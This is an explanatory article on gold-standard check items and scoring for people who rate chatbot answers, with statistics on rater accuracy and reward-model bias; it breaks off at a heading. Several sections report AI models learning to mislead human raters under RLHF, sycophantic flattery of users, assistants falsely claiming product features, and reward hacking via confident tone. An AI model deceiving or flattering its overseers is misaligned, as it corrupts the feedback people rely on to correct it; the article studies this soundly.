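# Gold-standard check items and calibration feedback for people who rate AI answers

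## What are gold items, and why use them on people who rate AI answers?

Gold items are tasks with known correct answers that the operator of a work queue mixes in with ordinary tasks to check workers and sometimes to teach them. The practice is common in crowdsourcing, where firms hand out small jobs, such as labelling images or transcribing text, to large numbers of people of unknown skill. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) lists comparison with such a "ground truth" among the ways to measure a worker's accuracy. Companies that build chatbots buy a newer kind of piecework, in which a person, usually called a preference rater, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or grades a single answer. Hidden gold always looks like any other item to the rater and serves mainly to measure accuracy. With visible gold, the rater sees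 the correct answer after judging, so the item can also teach.

The main reason to check preference raters closely is that a bad rating can change how a chatbot answers other people's questions, whereas a bad image label spoils one entry in a dataset.

### How a choice between two answers trains a model

Each comparison leaves a short record: the prompt, the two answers, and a label for the one the rater preferred. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe its two standard uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer raters will pick. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

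P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that A wins about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this reinforcement step, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated less likely. The other method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot on the pairs themselves.

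A reward model trained on this kind of preference data learns which answers are correct only through the raters' labels. Suppose a prompt asks whether 1,001 is a prime number. Answer A shows that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it and confidently concludes that it is prime. Answer B gives only 7 × 143. A rater in a hurry picks A. That label pushes the reward model toward favoring confidence and visible working, which also appear in thousands of answers to unrelated prompts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) names authoritative tone and formatting as examples of easily learned features that win approval and that training then exploits.

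Carelessness does less harm than persuasive wrong answers. Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as one who flips a coin on some share of the items. If 70 of 100 careful raters would choose B, and a fifth of all labels are coin flips, B still wins 66 times in 100. But when A is wrong and persuasive, most raters choose it even though they are paying attention. A gold item easy enough to expose the coin-flipper may therefore reveal very little about the attentive rater who falls for A.

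Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that light training against a reward model makes answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief more common when, on average, they earn a higher reward than answers that correct the user. They sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each test prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers used a reward model to select the best of several answers, agreement with the error became more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others. The experiment measured reward models, not the raters whose judgements trained them, so the link to human bias rests on the theory.

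### Evidence that ratings can reward persuasion

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this worry on human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models (about seven billion parameters) on two tasks. One was to answer a two-choice question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. They recruited 35 experienced readers through the freelance site Upwork and 10 students who knew Python, and had them judge outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

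Training raised the raters' approval in all three set-ups but barely raised correctness. The last column below covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
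| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Readers used their full three minutes on both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540), so laziness does not explain the change. The trained model's wrong answers were more convincing. It invented statistics that sounded relevant, while its predecessor's were sometimes nonsense, and it argued for one option throughout instead of starting with A and ending with B. Its faulty programs were harder to read, but they passed the few tests that raters thought to write.

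Wen and colleagues presented all this as the unintended result of ordinary training, but that part of the claim now looks weak. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in some 86–88% of examples. The reward model did not see the passage at all. Under those conditions, a model can improve its score only by sounding right. Wen replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model that could take in more text, supplied the full passages and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They do not dispute the general risk, and they repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

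This objection weakens the experiment's findings about training more than its findings about raters. However artificial the training was, raters with the passage on the screen accepted many more wrong answers once it had pushed a model towards sounding right. The numbers are a poor guide to how often a well-designed training pipeline produces such answers.

Later work has added evidence of the same tendency, though none of it repeats Wen's test on human raters. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants that RLHF had tuned for immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information on whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, it claimed the feature was there in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When it had information that the feature was missing, it still claimed the feature was there in 11.8% of cases before training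 and 67.9% after. Probes of the model's internal estimates suggested that training had made it report those estimates less faithfully, more than it had made them less accurate. The models were small, and most developers would choose a less crude target than immediate customer satisfaction.

A milder version of this problem occurred in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI concluded that this had probably contributed. Trial users had liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was off. Nobody trains or scores the customers who clicked, so the episode is only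 indirect evidence about paid raters.

### One gold item on its way through a queue

Appen, a company that supplies human annotation, calls gold items "test questions" and publishes instructions about them for its clients in *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*. The question about 1,001 can serve as an example.

The client first picks the item from the project's own data, marks B as correct and writes a reason, perhaps that 7 divides 1,001. Establishing a correct answer is harder for matters of preference. The client also decides whether the item may appear in the entry quiz, during work, or both. The quiz consists entirely of gold items, and a rater who falls below the client's minimum accuracy gets no work.

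Raters who pass move on to the real queue, where gold items appear at an interval the client chooses. Gold items always share a page with ordinary items, because they would be easy to spot alone. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends making them indistinguishable from the rest, so that raters treat them like any other item.

If a rater picks A, the software compares the choice with the stored answer, records a miss and counts it in the rater's score, which the client's dashboard lists as a "Trust Score". The rater then sees that B was correct and why, and can contest the item as wrong or unfair. This is visible gold. If the client ticks "Hide Answer", the rater doesn't see the correct answer, and the item becomes hidden gold. Appen recommends hidden gold where clients fear that raters are passing answers to one another, but notes that raters can't learn from answers they never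 see. A rater whose accuracy drops below the threshold is removed from the job, and the client can also discard that person's earlier work. If enough complaints convince the client that the gold answer was mistaken, correcting or disabling the item updates the scores, and raters who failed because of it may return.

### What developers disclose about checking their raters

Recent dataset papers report more about agreement between raters than about known answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes one of the more thorough procedures. More than 6,400 annotators took part. Three to five of them judged each pair of answers, and each wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could search the web but could not use language models. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that were closest together and dropped the pair if even those three were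 far apart. Agreement in the resulting data is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), partly because this filter removed disagreement. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students did the rating, and the project removed the 15% of samples on which they could not agree.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons, also has several raters judge the same items. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 10 annotators judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, and that 44% of the annotations include a written explanation of the choice. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial that did use gold items, with 90 preference raters. Two of every nine tasks were gold, and for half of the raters those two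 were plain attention tests, labelled as such. Liu and colleagues write that industry still relies mainly on checks by experts.

Agreement among raters is a weak defence against a persuasive wrong answer, because the same answer can fool most of them. If three raters judged each wrong answer independently, each with the 65.1% chance of accepting it from Wen's first set-up, a majority would accept it 72% of the time. When the typical rater is more likely than not to be fooled, adding raters makes a majority more likely to accept the wrong answer. Attention tests do not help much either, because raters who are fooled by a well-made argument have usually read it.

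Language models now do much of this rating. Some developers have them judge the pairs in place of people, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. GPT-4 made all the judgments in two preference datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), models label each pair's topic and desired qualities, and people check a random sample of 500. People still write the principles that a model judge applies, so the method reduces annotation without removing human choices, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out. Gold items work on model raters as they do on people. RewardBench, a public test of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, is in effect a gold set, and GPT-4 scored 86.0% on it. Wang and colleagues add that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025.

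### Calibration, discrimination and response bias

"Calibration" has two meanings in this area. Annotation firms use it to mean bringing raters into line with the guidelines, so that everyone marks the same answer the same way. Forecasters use it to mean that confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the judgments a person makes with 80% confidence should turn out right. A rater who follows the guidelines on 70% of items and always gives her confidence as 70% is perfectly calibrated in the forecasters' sense, but may well fail an annotation firm's calibration test. From here on, the word has the forecasters' meaning.

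The raters in Wen's experiment gave a confidence with each judgment, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, but we can't tell from these figures whether the raters were calibrated. The pay scheme for programming deliberately discouraged answers of 50%, and Wen and colleagues warn against reading the labels as true probabilities.

A rater can also be well calibrated and still be useless. If half the answers in a queue are wrong, a rater who marks every answer "50% likely to be correct" is perfectly calibrated but hasn't told any right answers from wrong ones. The ability to tell them apart is called discrimination. Response bias is a general tendency to accept or reject answers, and it can change while discrimination stays the same.

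Suppose a rater judges 100 answers one at a time, 50 of them right and 50 wrong but persuasive. She accepts 40 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. After some training she accepts 30 of the right ones and about 18 of the wrong ones. Far fewer wrong answers now get through, and whoever ran the training will be pleased. The standard measure of discrimination, d-prime, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of right answers she accepts, F is the share of wrong answers she accepts, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve (z of 0.5 is 0, and z of 0.8 is about 0.84). Before training, d′ is z(0.8) − z(0.6), or 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. Afterwards H is 0.6 and F is about 0.37, which gives 0.25 + 0.34, again 0.59. She has become more suspicious of everything. A common measure of response bias, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], goes from −0.55, a clear lean towards accepting,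 to about 0.04, almost none.

| Rater | Right answers accepted (of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | Correct judgments (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 30 | 60 | 0.59 |
| After, more suspicious | 30 | about 18 | 62 | 0.59 |
| After, more discerning | 40 | about 18 | 72 | about 1.2 |

The last row shows the result the trainer wanted. If the gold set contained only persuasive wrong answers, the trainer could not tell this result from the one in the row above, because both raters would go from catching 20 of the 50 to catching about 32. Appen advises clients to balance their gold answers between yes and no, and a balanced set also reveals the difference. The difference affects the chatbot too, since the suspicious rater now rejects 20 right answers, up from 10, and those labels are also used in training.

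A suspicious rater who must choose between two answers cannot simply reject more of them, so they tend to distrust a style instead, perhaps by marking down whichever answer is longer or more polished. Gold items will reveal this bias only if the longer or more polished answer is sometimes the correct one.

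## What can count as a correct answer when the task is to state a preference?

A gold item needs a correct judgment, and many comparisons between two chatbot answers don't have one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* reprints an example from a public dataset in which a user asks for the history of the bed. Both answers give a reasonable summary, from simple platforms to adjustable mattresses, but one is longer and has more on the ancient world. A rater who prefers the shorter answer hasn't made a mistake, and an operator who marked her down would be penalising her for her taste.

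Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often raters split like this. They obtained the individual votes for two datasets that had previously been released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, where four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs that drew only ties and slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, they disagreed in 24% of pairs. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs to identify the causes, sometimes finding more than one per pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the splits in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Layout and ambiguous prompts were also common causes. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24% of the splits,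 respectively.

When raters disagree over an answer's length, nobody is wrong, but when they disagree because some missed a false statement, there is usually a correct judgment. Vote counts alone don't show which kind of disagreement occurred.

Even one person's preference can change within days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to their own past questions, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their first choices. They picked the same side 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one answer "much" better, and 59% when they had called it "slightly" better. The group was tiny and the answers drew on personal memories, so preferences on factual items may well be steadier. Still, if their first "slight" preferences had been used as gold answers, the same people would have been marked wrong about four times in ten.

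Narrowing the question often gives it a correct answer. If the guidelines ask which answer has fewer factual errors, or which is safer, a rater's taste for brevity no longer matters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that language models labelled pairs better when they received a written statement of the intended preference, although some preferences remained ill-defined even under a strict protocol. A gold item that states its criterion tests whether a rater can apply that criterion, but it can't show that her overall preferences are right.

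### Questions with an answer that someone can check

The safest gold answers don't depend on anyone's preferences. The operator can check a mathematics answer by calculation, find faults in a program by running tests, and check an answer about a passage against the text. The operator then pairs an answer that passes the check with one that fails, and uses the passing answer as the gold answer.

Each kind of check verifies something fairly narrow. A correct final number can follow from faulty reasoning, and a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. Checking an answer against a passage shows only whether the answer is faithful to that passage. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes preference pairs built partly from such checks, in which language models classed the claims in each answer as fully supported, partly supported,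 unsupported or contradicted by legal text retrieved by a search. If that text is out of date, the faithful answer is wrong about the law but is still preferred.

Checkable questions can also be conspicuous. A rater who has spent the morning comparing wedding speeches will notice a puzzle about prime numbers.

### Planted errors and programmatic gold

An operator can make gold items that look like ordinary work by copying a good answer and putting an error in the copy. The copy is then worse in at least that respect. The answer key is correct only if the original was right where the operator changed it and the change is a real error.

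In 2011, Oleson and colleagues proposed a way to do this in bulk, which they called programmatic gold. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, people audit data that workers have already annotated and decide which alterations to make, and software applies them to produce new gold items. Suppose an audit shows that raters often miss a wrong unit in medical answers. The operator collects 200 answers whose doses a pharmacist has confirmed, and a script changes micrograms to milligrams in a copy of each. The operator knows what kind of error each of the 200 new gold items contains, and so can tell from a rater's misses which errors that rater tends to overlook.

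The method has three weaknesses as a test of persuasion. It produces only the kinds of error that somebody thought of. A script that changes one figure leaves the rest of the answer alone, so the explanation may still lead to the old figure, and a rater can catch the contradiction without knowing anything about medicine. The persuasive answers in Wen's experiment were harder because they argued for the wrong option throughout. A near-identical pair also shows the rater where the error is, since they can compare the two texts word by word and look up the one thing that differs.

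### Agreement among experts

When no calculation or document can determine the correct answer, operators often rely on agreement among annotators. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of when a chatbot should apply a user's stored preferences, had three annotators label every case without seeing the authors' labels, and kept only the cases on which all three agreed. This excluded, for example, cases where one annotator found an unusual formatting style readable and another found it out of place in a formal letter.

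Unanimity of this kind shows that several people, working separately, read the guidelines the same way, but it is weaker evidence that they are right. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, note that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. They fitted a statistical model to crowdsourced labels of word meanings. The model gave a degree of certainty for each gold label, and the crowd's labels cost less than half as much as conventional annotation. But such a model, like a majority vote, fails when nearly all the annotators make the same mistake.

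Keeping only unanimous items also discards some of the most useful material. The divided pairs that Zhang traced to errors include answers whose faults some raters caught and others missed. Those pairs are among the first to examine when looking for persuasive wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues raise a different objection in *How Humans Help LLMs*. A careful rater may differ from an expert for good reasons, so comparing their answers is a noisy measure of the rater's effort. They propose showing the same rater the same item twice and checking whether her answers match. This exposes people who answer at random, but not someone who falls for the same argument both times.

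### Instructed checks

An instructed check adds a sentence such as "please select the first option" to an ordinary item. The correct answer is certain because the operator specified it, but the check measures only whether the rater read the sentence.

One check printed by Liu and colleagues counts the less safe answer as correct, even though the instructions ask raters to choose the safer one. A user asks how to make a former partner feel bad through social media. The first answer advises against revenge, and the second explains how to go about it. A sentence added to the prompt tells raters to select the second, so a rater who misses that sentence and judges the two answers well fails the check.

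### Letting a reward model choose the gold

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues propose using a reward model to find gold items in the queue. Two criteria from their theory of how pay should depend on checks guide the search.

First, the answer to a gold item should be certain. If careful people would split evenly over a pair, the operator can't tell a thoughtful choice from a random one. Second, and close to Appen's advice, gold items should have the same format as the ordinary items and come from the same distribution, so that a rater's score on them also describes the rest of her work.

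The procedure begins with unlabelled pairs. For each prompt x with answers y1 and y2, the reward model scores both answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability P that people would prefer y1. The certainty score is

c = |P(y1 preferred to y2) − 1/2|

The value of c is 0 when the model gives the two answers equal probability, and it approaches 0.5 as the probability of either answer approaches 1. A gap of one point gives c = 0.23, while a gap of five points, where P is 0.993, gives c = 0.493. The operator computes c for every pair and takes the n pairs with the highest values. In each pair, the answer the model rates as more probable is the gold answer. Because the items come from the queue, they meet the second criterion almost automatically.

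To test the score, Liu and colleagues ran a Skywork reward model on six preference datasets and compared its choices with the recorded labels. In most datasets, it matched the label more than 90% of the time on the most certain tenth of pairs, well above its accuracy on all pairs. Two other reward models showed the same pattern.

That is good evidence that a confident reward model can predict the label, but it doesn't show that the label is true. GPT-4 labeled one of the six datasets, UltraFeedback, so there the test compared one model with another. In a safety dataset, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, which probably made the choice easier.

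Zhang and colleagues got less reassuring results when they tested whether the same score could separate pairs that divided raters from pairs on which raters agreed. If one draws a pair of each kind at random, a useful score should usually show less certainty for the divided pair. With Bradley–Terry reward models they trained themselves, it did so only 44–49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the Skywork model that Liu and colleagues used still gave one answer an average 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% on pairs with an agreed winner. Both results cover the whole range of scores, so the score may be more reliable at the very top, but an operator who lowers the cut-off to get more gold items has less reason to trust it.

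Disagreement among several language models might be a better sign that an item is disputable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders at sorting texts into categories. In the studies with more reliable coding, the models' agreement with a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones, and the models also disagreed more with one another on texts that divided people. However, the paper did not test choices between chatbot answers, and a panel of models gives no warning when they all make the same error.

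### When the reward model and the raters make the same mistake

A reward model trained on human choices should give its most confident predictions on pairs where almost everyone would choose the same answer. In most of these pairs, one answer will be plainly bad. Such pairs make sound gold items for catching careless raters, but they reveal little about whether raters are misled by persuasive wrong answers. When a wrong answer fools half of all raters, a well-trained model would give each answer a probability near 0.5, so the pair would never rank among the most confident predictions. But a wrong answer that fools nearly everyone would get a high probability and be entered in the key as correct.

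A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it detects 99% of cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. A person chosen at random tests positive, and the question in the prompt is how likely she is to have the disease.

Answer A, laid out with a heading and numbered steps, gives 95% on the grounds that only 5% of healthy people get a false alarm. Answer B reads, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's about 2%, because false alarms far outnumber real cases." B is right. Of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive, while 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy people also test positive, so only 99 of the 5,094 positives, or 1.9%, are real cases.

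Suppose the reward model learned from raters who like structure and confidence, and it scores A four points above B. Then P is 0.98 and c is 0.48, so the pair goes near the top of the list with A as its gold answer. A rater who does the arithmetic and chooses B gets a miss. If this is visible gold, she also sees a correction that gives 95% as the right answer.

The scores in this example are invented, but the bias behind them has been measured. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found that all of them scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were introduced with a phrase like the one in B. When the correct answer was hedged this way, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers published findings that people tend to choose longer answers and answers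 that agree with the user, and that reward models learn both tendencies. None of these studies measures how often a top-n selection would put a wrong answer into the key. The 90% agreement figure can't show this either, because the labels may contain the same bias.

Some biases are easier for a human reviewer to catch than others. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The preferences of reward models trained on Skywork's data differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of the comparisons, and in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness. A person reviewing the selected gold items would have a fair chance of catching such cases, since most people did not share the models' preference.

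For lists, by contrast, the models disagreed with people only about 15% of the time. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data, when just one answer contained a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A reviewer who shares this preference may approve a badly reasoned list for the same reason the model chose it.

An operator also cannot assume that a reward model favours long answers over short ones, or the reverse. Fein and colleagues found that several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the bias towards length, penalised long answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

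Liu and colleagues offer a safeguard by having human experts filter the reward model's initial selection. But the experts may repeat the raters' mistake if they just read A and B and record which they prefer. A statistician who works out the probability before reading either answer will find the error. For checkable questions, the operator can take the key from the calculation instead of the reward model, and use the reward model to find questions where it scores the wrong answer well above the right one. Those pairs are promising candidates for persuasive gold because a model of human preference has already ranked them incorrectly.

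### Building persuasive gold items

None of the studies above has tested the design proposed here. It starts with a checkable question that resembles ordinary work. The disease example would stand out less if the user gave the same three figures, said that a screening test had come back positive, and asked how worried to be.

After a calculation determines the correct answer, a language model writes the strongest case it can for the wrong one. Such items alone would make a poor gold set, because raters could score 100% by always choosing the plainer text, and they would learn to do so from visible gold items.

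So the model also writes the strongest case for the right answer, under the same instructions, and a plain version of each. The four texts can form four kinds of pair. With equal numbers of each kind, a rule based on style gains nothing:

| Pair | Score from always choosing the plainer answer | Score from always choosing the more polished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive wrong, plain right | 100% | 0% |
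| Persuasive right, plain wrong | 0% | 100% |
| Both persuasive | about 50% | about 50% |
| Both plain | about 50% | about 50% |
| Whole set | about 50% | about 50% |

A rater can score above 50% on this set only by learning something about the content. The first row measures resistance to a persuasive wrong answer, and the second shows whether that resistance has led the rater to reject good answers that are well written. Each rater should see only one pair per question, since a rater who has learned that the answer is 2% no longer needs to judge the next argument about it.

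Greater length, lists, technical terms and expressions of doubt should also each appear in the correct answer about half the time. Existing experiments offer some methods for this. Fein and colleagues had a small model attempt school mathematics problems 100 times each, checked the results, and kept one right solution and one wrong one of similar length (about 171 and 184 words on average). They then had the model stretch the right solution to about 477 words. The right solution is still the correct choice whichever version a rater sees. Bharadwaj and colleagues addressed another possible giveaway, the traces that rewriting leaves in a text. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewritten versions. A planted error could go through the same double rewriting, provided someone checks afterwards that the error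 is still there and that no new one has been introduced.

The operator still has to test whether the persuasive answers persuade raters. A trial with raters who receive no feedback would show how many choose the wrong answer in each pair. Items that almost nobody gets wrong can stay in the set as easy checks, but they shouldn't count as persuasive gold items. If nearly everyone gets an item wrong, the operator should recheck the calculation before using it.

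### When the gold answer is wrong

Published figures on errors in gold sets for preference raters are scarce. The closest comes from *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, which repeated the labelling with independent judges and rebuilt the preference pairs from the new labels. Of the original pairs, 91.7% kept their direction and 1.2% reversed. The reversal rate is low, but the judges were all language models, and a mistake they shared would not appear in it.

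Even scattered errors lower good raters' scores more than bad raters'. If a rater is right on a share a of two-choice items, and a share e of the gold answers is wrong at random, her measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a rater who is right 95% of the time scores 86% on average, and one who flips a coin still scores 50%. A client who demands 90% would dismiss many raters who deserved to pass.

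Errors in the gold answers do more harm when they favour persuasive wrong answers. Suppose 10 of 100 gold items have such errors. A rater who is right 95% of the time will score 86% on average. Another rater does equally well on the other 90 items but falls for 7 of the 10 persuasive wrong answers. She scores 92.5% and keeps her job, because those 7 mistakes match the key.

Google's patent *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes choosing gold items based on workers' responses and those workers' accuracy, then removing items that become too old or prove too subjective. This is sensible for ordinary labelling, but it could remove a gold item with a persuasive wrong answer. If the software treats disagreement among accurate workers as a sign of subjectivity, it may delete an item that fools half of them, even though the item was included to catch that mistake.

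Appen lets raters contest visible gold, and their complaints can help. The rater who worked out 1.9% can write down her arithmetic, which is more useful than a count of votes. But raters wrongly marked correct by the key have no reason to complain, and nobody can contest hidden gold because nobody sees the answer. When strong raters keep missing an item, the operator still has to check the calculation, the test results or the passage, because the raters' answers alone can't show whether the item is a good trap or has the wrong key.

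## How are raters scored, and how many gold items does it take?

The simplest score is the share of gold items a rater gets right. Operators usually compare it with a pass mark, and some tie pay to it. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of filtering the main method of quality control on crowdsourcing platforms. Failing a good rater is unfair to the rater and costs the operator money, because other people usually have to redo a failed rater's items.

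### Pass marks and luck

Suppose a rater would get a share p of items right over a very long run. Her score on a short run still depends partly on luck. If the gold items are equally hard and she judges each one independently, the chance that she gets exactly k of n right is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 20 gold items and a pass mark of 70%, she needs at least 14 right. For a rater with p = 0.8, adding up P(k) from 14 to 20 gives 0.913, so she fails about 9% of the time. For p = 0.6 the same sum is 0.25, so a rater who ought to fail gets through one time in four.

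| Gold items | Needed to pass | An 80% rater fails | A 60% rater passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 12% | 38% |
| 20 | 14 | 9% | 25% |
| 50 | 35 | 3% | 10% |
| 100 | 70 | 0.6% | 2.5% |

When most raters in a pool are good, a 9% chance of wrongly dismissing each good rater can lead to many wrong dismissals. In a pool of 1,000 raters, where 900 are 80% accurate and 100 are 60% accurate, the 20-item check removes about 78 good raters and 75 weak ones. A 100-item check removes about 5 good raters and 98 weak ones.

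Repeating a short check makes a rater more likely to fail by chance. If the operator sets 20 fresh items every week and judges each week separately, about 60% of raters who are right 80% of the time will fail at least once in ten weeks. Combining the results across weeks avoids most of these failures because early bad luck averages out, provided the rater passes the first few weeks.

An operator who doesn't need an immediate verdict can use the score to update an estimate of the rater's accuracy. The usual method starts with imaginary earlier results, say 8 right and 2 wrong if raters in this pool tend to be about 80% accurate, and adds the real ones. If the rater gets 14 of 20 gold items right, the new estimate is 22 out of 30, or 73%. This posterior estimate starts close to what the operator already believed and moves towards the rater's own record as gold items accumulate.

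A score can also take account of how hard each item was. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* puts a rater's commitment θ, between 0 and 1, into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(r(A) − r(B))))

At θ = 0 a rater chooses at random, and at θ = 1 she chooses as the ordinary formula predicts. The operator picks the θ that best fits her answers. If A scores five points above B, a rater with θ = 0.5 is about eleven times as likely to pick B as one with θ = 1. If the gap is one point, she is only 1.4 times as likely, so picking the lower-scored answer on a close item barely lowers her estimated θ. But if the scores come from a reward model that favors polished answers, as the raters do, then the more persuasive the error a rater catches, the more careless she will look.

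### Error tables and weighted votes

A single percentage doesn't show which mistakes a rater makes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, instead described each observer with a table of error rates. Each row stands for a possible true answer, and its entries give the chance that the observer reports each option when that answer is true. Dawid and Skene were working with medical records, where the patient's true condition may never be known.

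For preference raters, the obvious rows are "the left answer is better" and "the right answer is better". Such a table would expose someone who favours the left side of the screen, but it wouldn't show whether she falls for persuasive writing. With gold items of the kind proposed earlier, an operator could label the options "polished" and "plain" instead. Here is an invented rater with 40 gold items:

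| | Picks the polished answer | Picks the plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Polished answer is right (20 items) | 19 | 1 |
| Plain answer is right (20 items) | 11 | 9 |

Her overall score is 28 out of 40, or 70%. But her two possible votes deserve very different weights. She picks the plain answer in 45% of the cases where it is right and 5% of the cases where it is wrong, so that vote is nine times as likely when the plain answer is right. Her vote for a polished answer is only 1.7 times as likely when the polished answer is right. (The nine rests on a single item in the top right cell, so nobody should take it literally.)

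Weights like these let an operator combine several raters' votes on an ordinary item. In the simplest version, where each rater has one accuracy p whichever answer is right, a vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by p/(1 − p). An 80% rater's vote multiplies them by 4 and a 60% rater's by 1.5. If one 80% rater chooses A and three 60% raters choose B, the odds still favour A by 4 to 3.4.

Dawid and Skene's method can also estimate the tables without any gold. It starts by guessing the right answers, often by majority vote. It then fills in each rater's table as if those guesses were correct, uses the tables to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right, and repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing much.

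Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied this to preference data in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They defined a rater's reliability as the average chance of a correct report across three possible judgments (A, B or a tie). The mean over the 227 raters of the MultiPref dataset was 0.646, where random answers would give about 0.33. Most raters fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of the few below 0.4 had labelled too little for the method to estimate their tables properly, a weakness that Jin and colleagues call the model's main drawback. The method classed 29% of pairs as ties, against 12% when all votes counted equally. The researchers left ties out of training and gave extra weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed, which brought mostly modest gains in the finished chatbots.

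Huang and colleagues describe the "true preference" in their model as a statistical summary of people's judgments and don't claim that it is objectively correct. The difference between people's judgments and the correct answer is serious when wrong answers are persuasive, because the method relies on most raters being right. Suppose ten raters each judge the same 100 items. All ten get the 80 easy items right, but on the other 20, a persuasive wrong answer fools the same seven raters. The method starts from the majority vote, so it gives those seven a score of 100% and the three who were right a score of 80%. In the next round the votes of the seven count for even more, so the wrong answers stay.

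A few gold items don't correct the ranking if the operator scores them together with the ordinary items. Suppose the operator supplies the correct answers for 5 of the 20 persuasive items. The seven raters then score 95% and the three score 85%. The three overtake the seven only when more than half of the persuasive items are gold. If the operator instead scores everyone on 25 gold items alone, 5 persuasive and 20 easy, the seven score 80% and the three score 100%.

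### The square-root rule

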